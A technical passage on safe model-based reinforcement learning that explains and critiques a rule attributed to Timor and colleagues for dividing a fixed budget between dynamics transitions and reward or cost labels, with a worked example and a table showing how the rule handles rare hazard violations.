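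### Dividing a budget between transitions and labels

Labels can be much more expensive than recorded motion, especially when people have to inspect images by hand. Timor and colleagues derived a rule for splitting a fixed budget between transitions, which train the dynamics, and reward labels. The rule also applies to cost labels if the cost function meets the same assumptions.

They assume that each model's error falls as a power of the number of its samples:

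$$\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}} = A_d\,N_{\text{dyn}}^{-\alpha}, \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{rew}} = A_r\,N_{\text{rew}}^{-\beta}.$$

Here $\beta$ is an exponent, unlike in SOOPER's formula. The rule minimises their bound on the error in predicted return, which weights the dynamics error by

$$\kappa = \frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)}{1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)}$$

relative to the reward error. At the best split, one more unit of money would reduce the bound equally whether it bought transitions or labels. This gives

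$$\frac{N_{\text{dyn}}}{N_{\text{rew}}} = \kappa\,\frac{\alpha\,c_{\text{rew}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}}{\beta\,c_{\text{dyn}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}},$$

where $c_{\text{rew}}$ and $c_{\text{dyn}}$ are the prices of a label and a transition.

In a small artificial environment, Timor and colleagues fitted the dynamics error as $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}} = 0.34\,N_{\text{dyn}}^{-0.11}$ and the reward error as $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}} = 90.4\,N_{\text{rew}}^{-0.96}$. Doubling the number of reward labels nearly halves the reward error, while doubling the number of transitions reduces the dynamics error by only 7%.

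In an example with a budget of 100,000 units, each transition uses 1 unit and each label uses 10. With a discount of 0.9, a fixed plan and $L_f = L_r = 1$, the multiplier $\kappa$ is 9. The best split is about 70,700 transitions and 2,930 labels, which gives errors of 0.100 and 0.042. The formula gives the same ratio of about 24 transitions per label.

The answer depends heavily on $\kappa$. When Timor and colleagues calculated $\kappa$ from the largest possible slopes of the functions, the recommended ratio was typically about 2,000 times too high on a set of standard control problems. Using the sensitivities of the true value function gave accurate ratios, but those sensitivities may be impractical to measure in a large system. The table repeats the example with other values of $\kappa$.

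| Case | $\kappa$ | Transitions | Labels | Expected violations among the labels at a 0.2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth reward, as above | 9 | 70,700 | 2,930 | 6 |
| Cost that rises from 0 to 1 over 2 cm ($L_r = 50$) | 450 | 95,300 | 470 | 1 |
| $\kappa$ reduced 2,000-fold | 0.0045 | 650 | 9,935 | 20 |

A sharper hazard edge raises $\kappa$, so the rule shifts money from labels to transitions. With a true 0-or-1 cost, $\kappa$ has no upper limit, and the rule would allocate almost all the money to transitions. But even 470 labels drawn at random at a 0.2% base rate have a 39% chance of containing no violations.

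The error terms are also a poor fit for rare violations. The bound uses the largest error in any state, which stays near 1 until the head has learned every hazard. The fitted curves use the average squared error, which is only 0.002 for a head that always predicts 0 at this base rate. The largest error also wouldn't follow a smooth power law, because labels from safe floor teach the head almost nothing about a hazard it hasn't seen, while a few labels from inside that hazard can remove most of the error at once. The rule treats every label as equally useful, so it gives a designer no reason to spend the money on labeling steps where the robot came close to a hazard.
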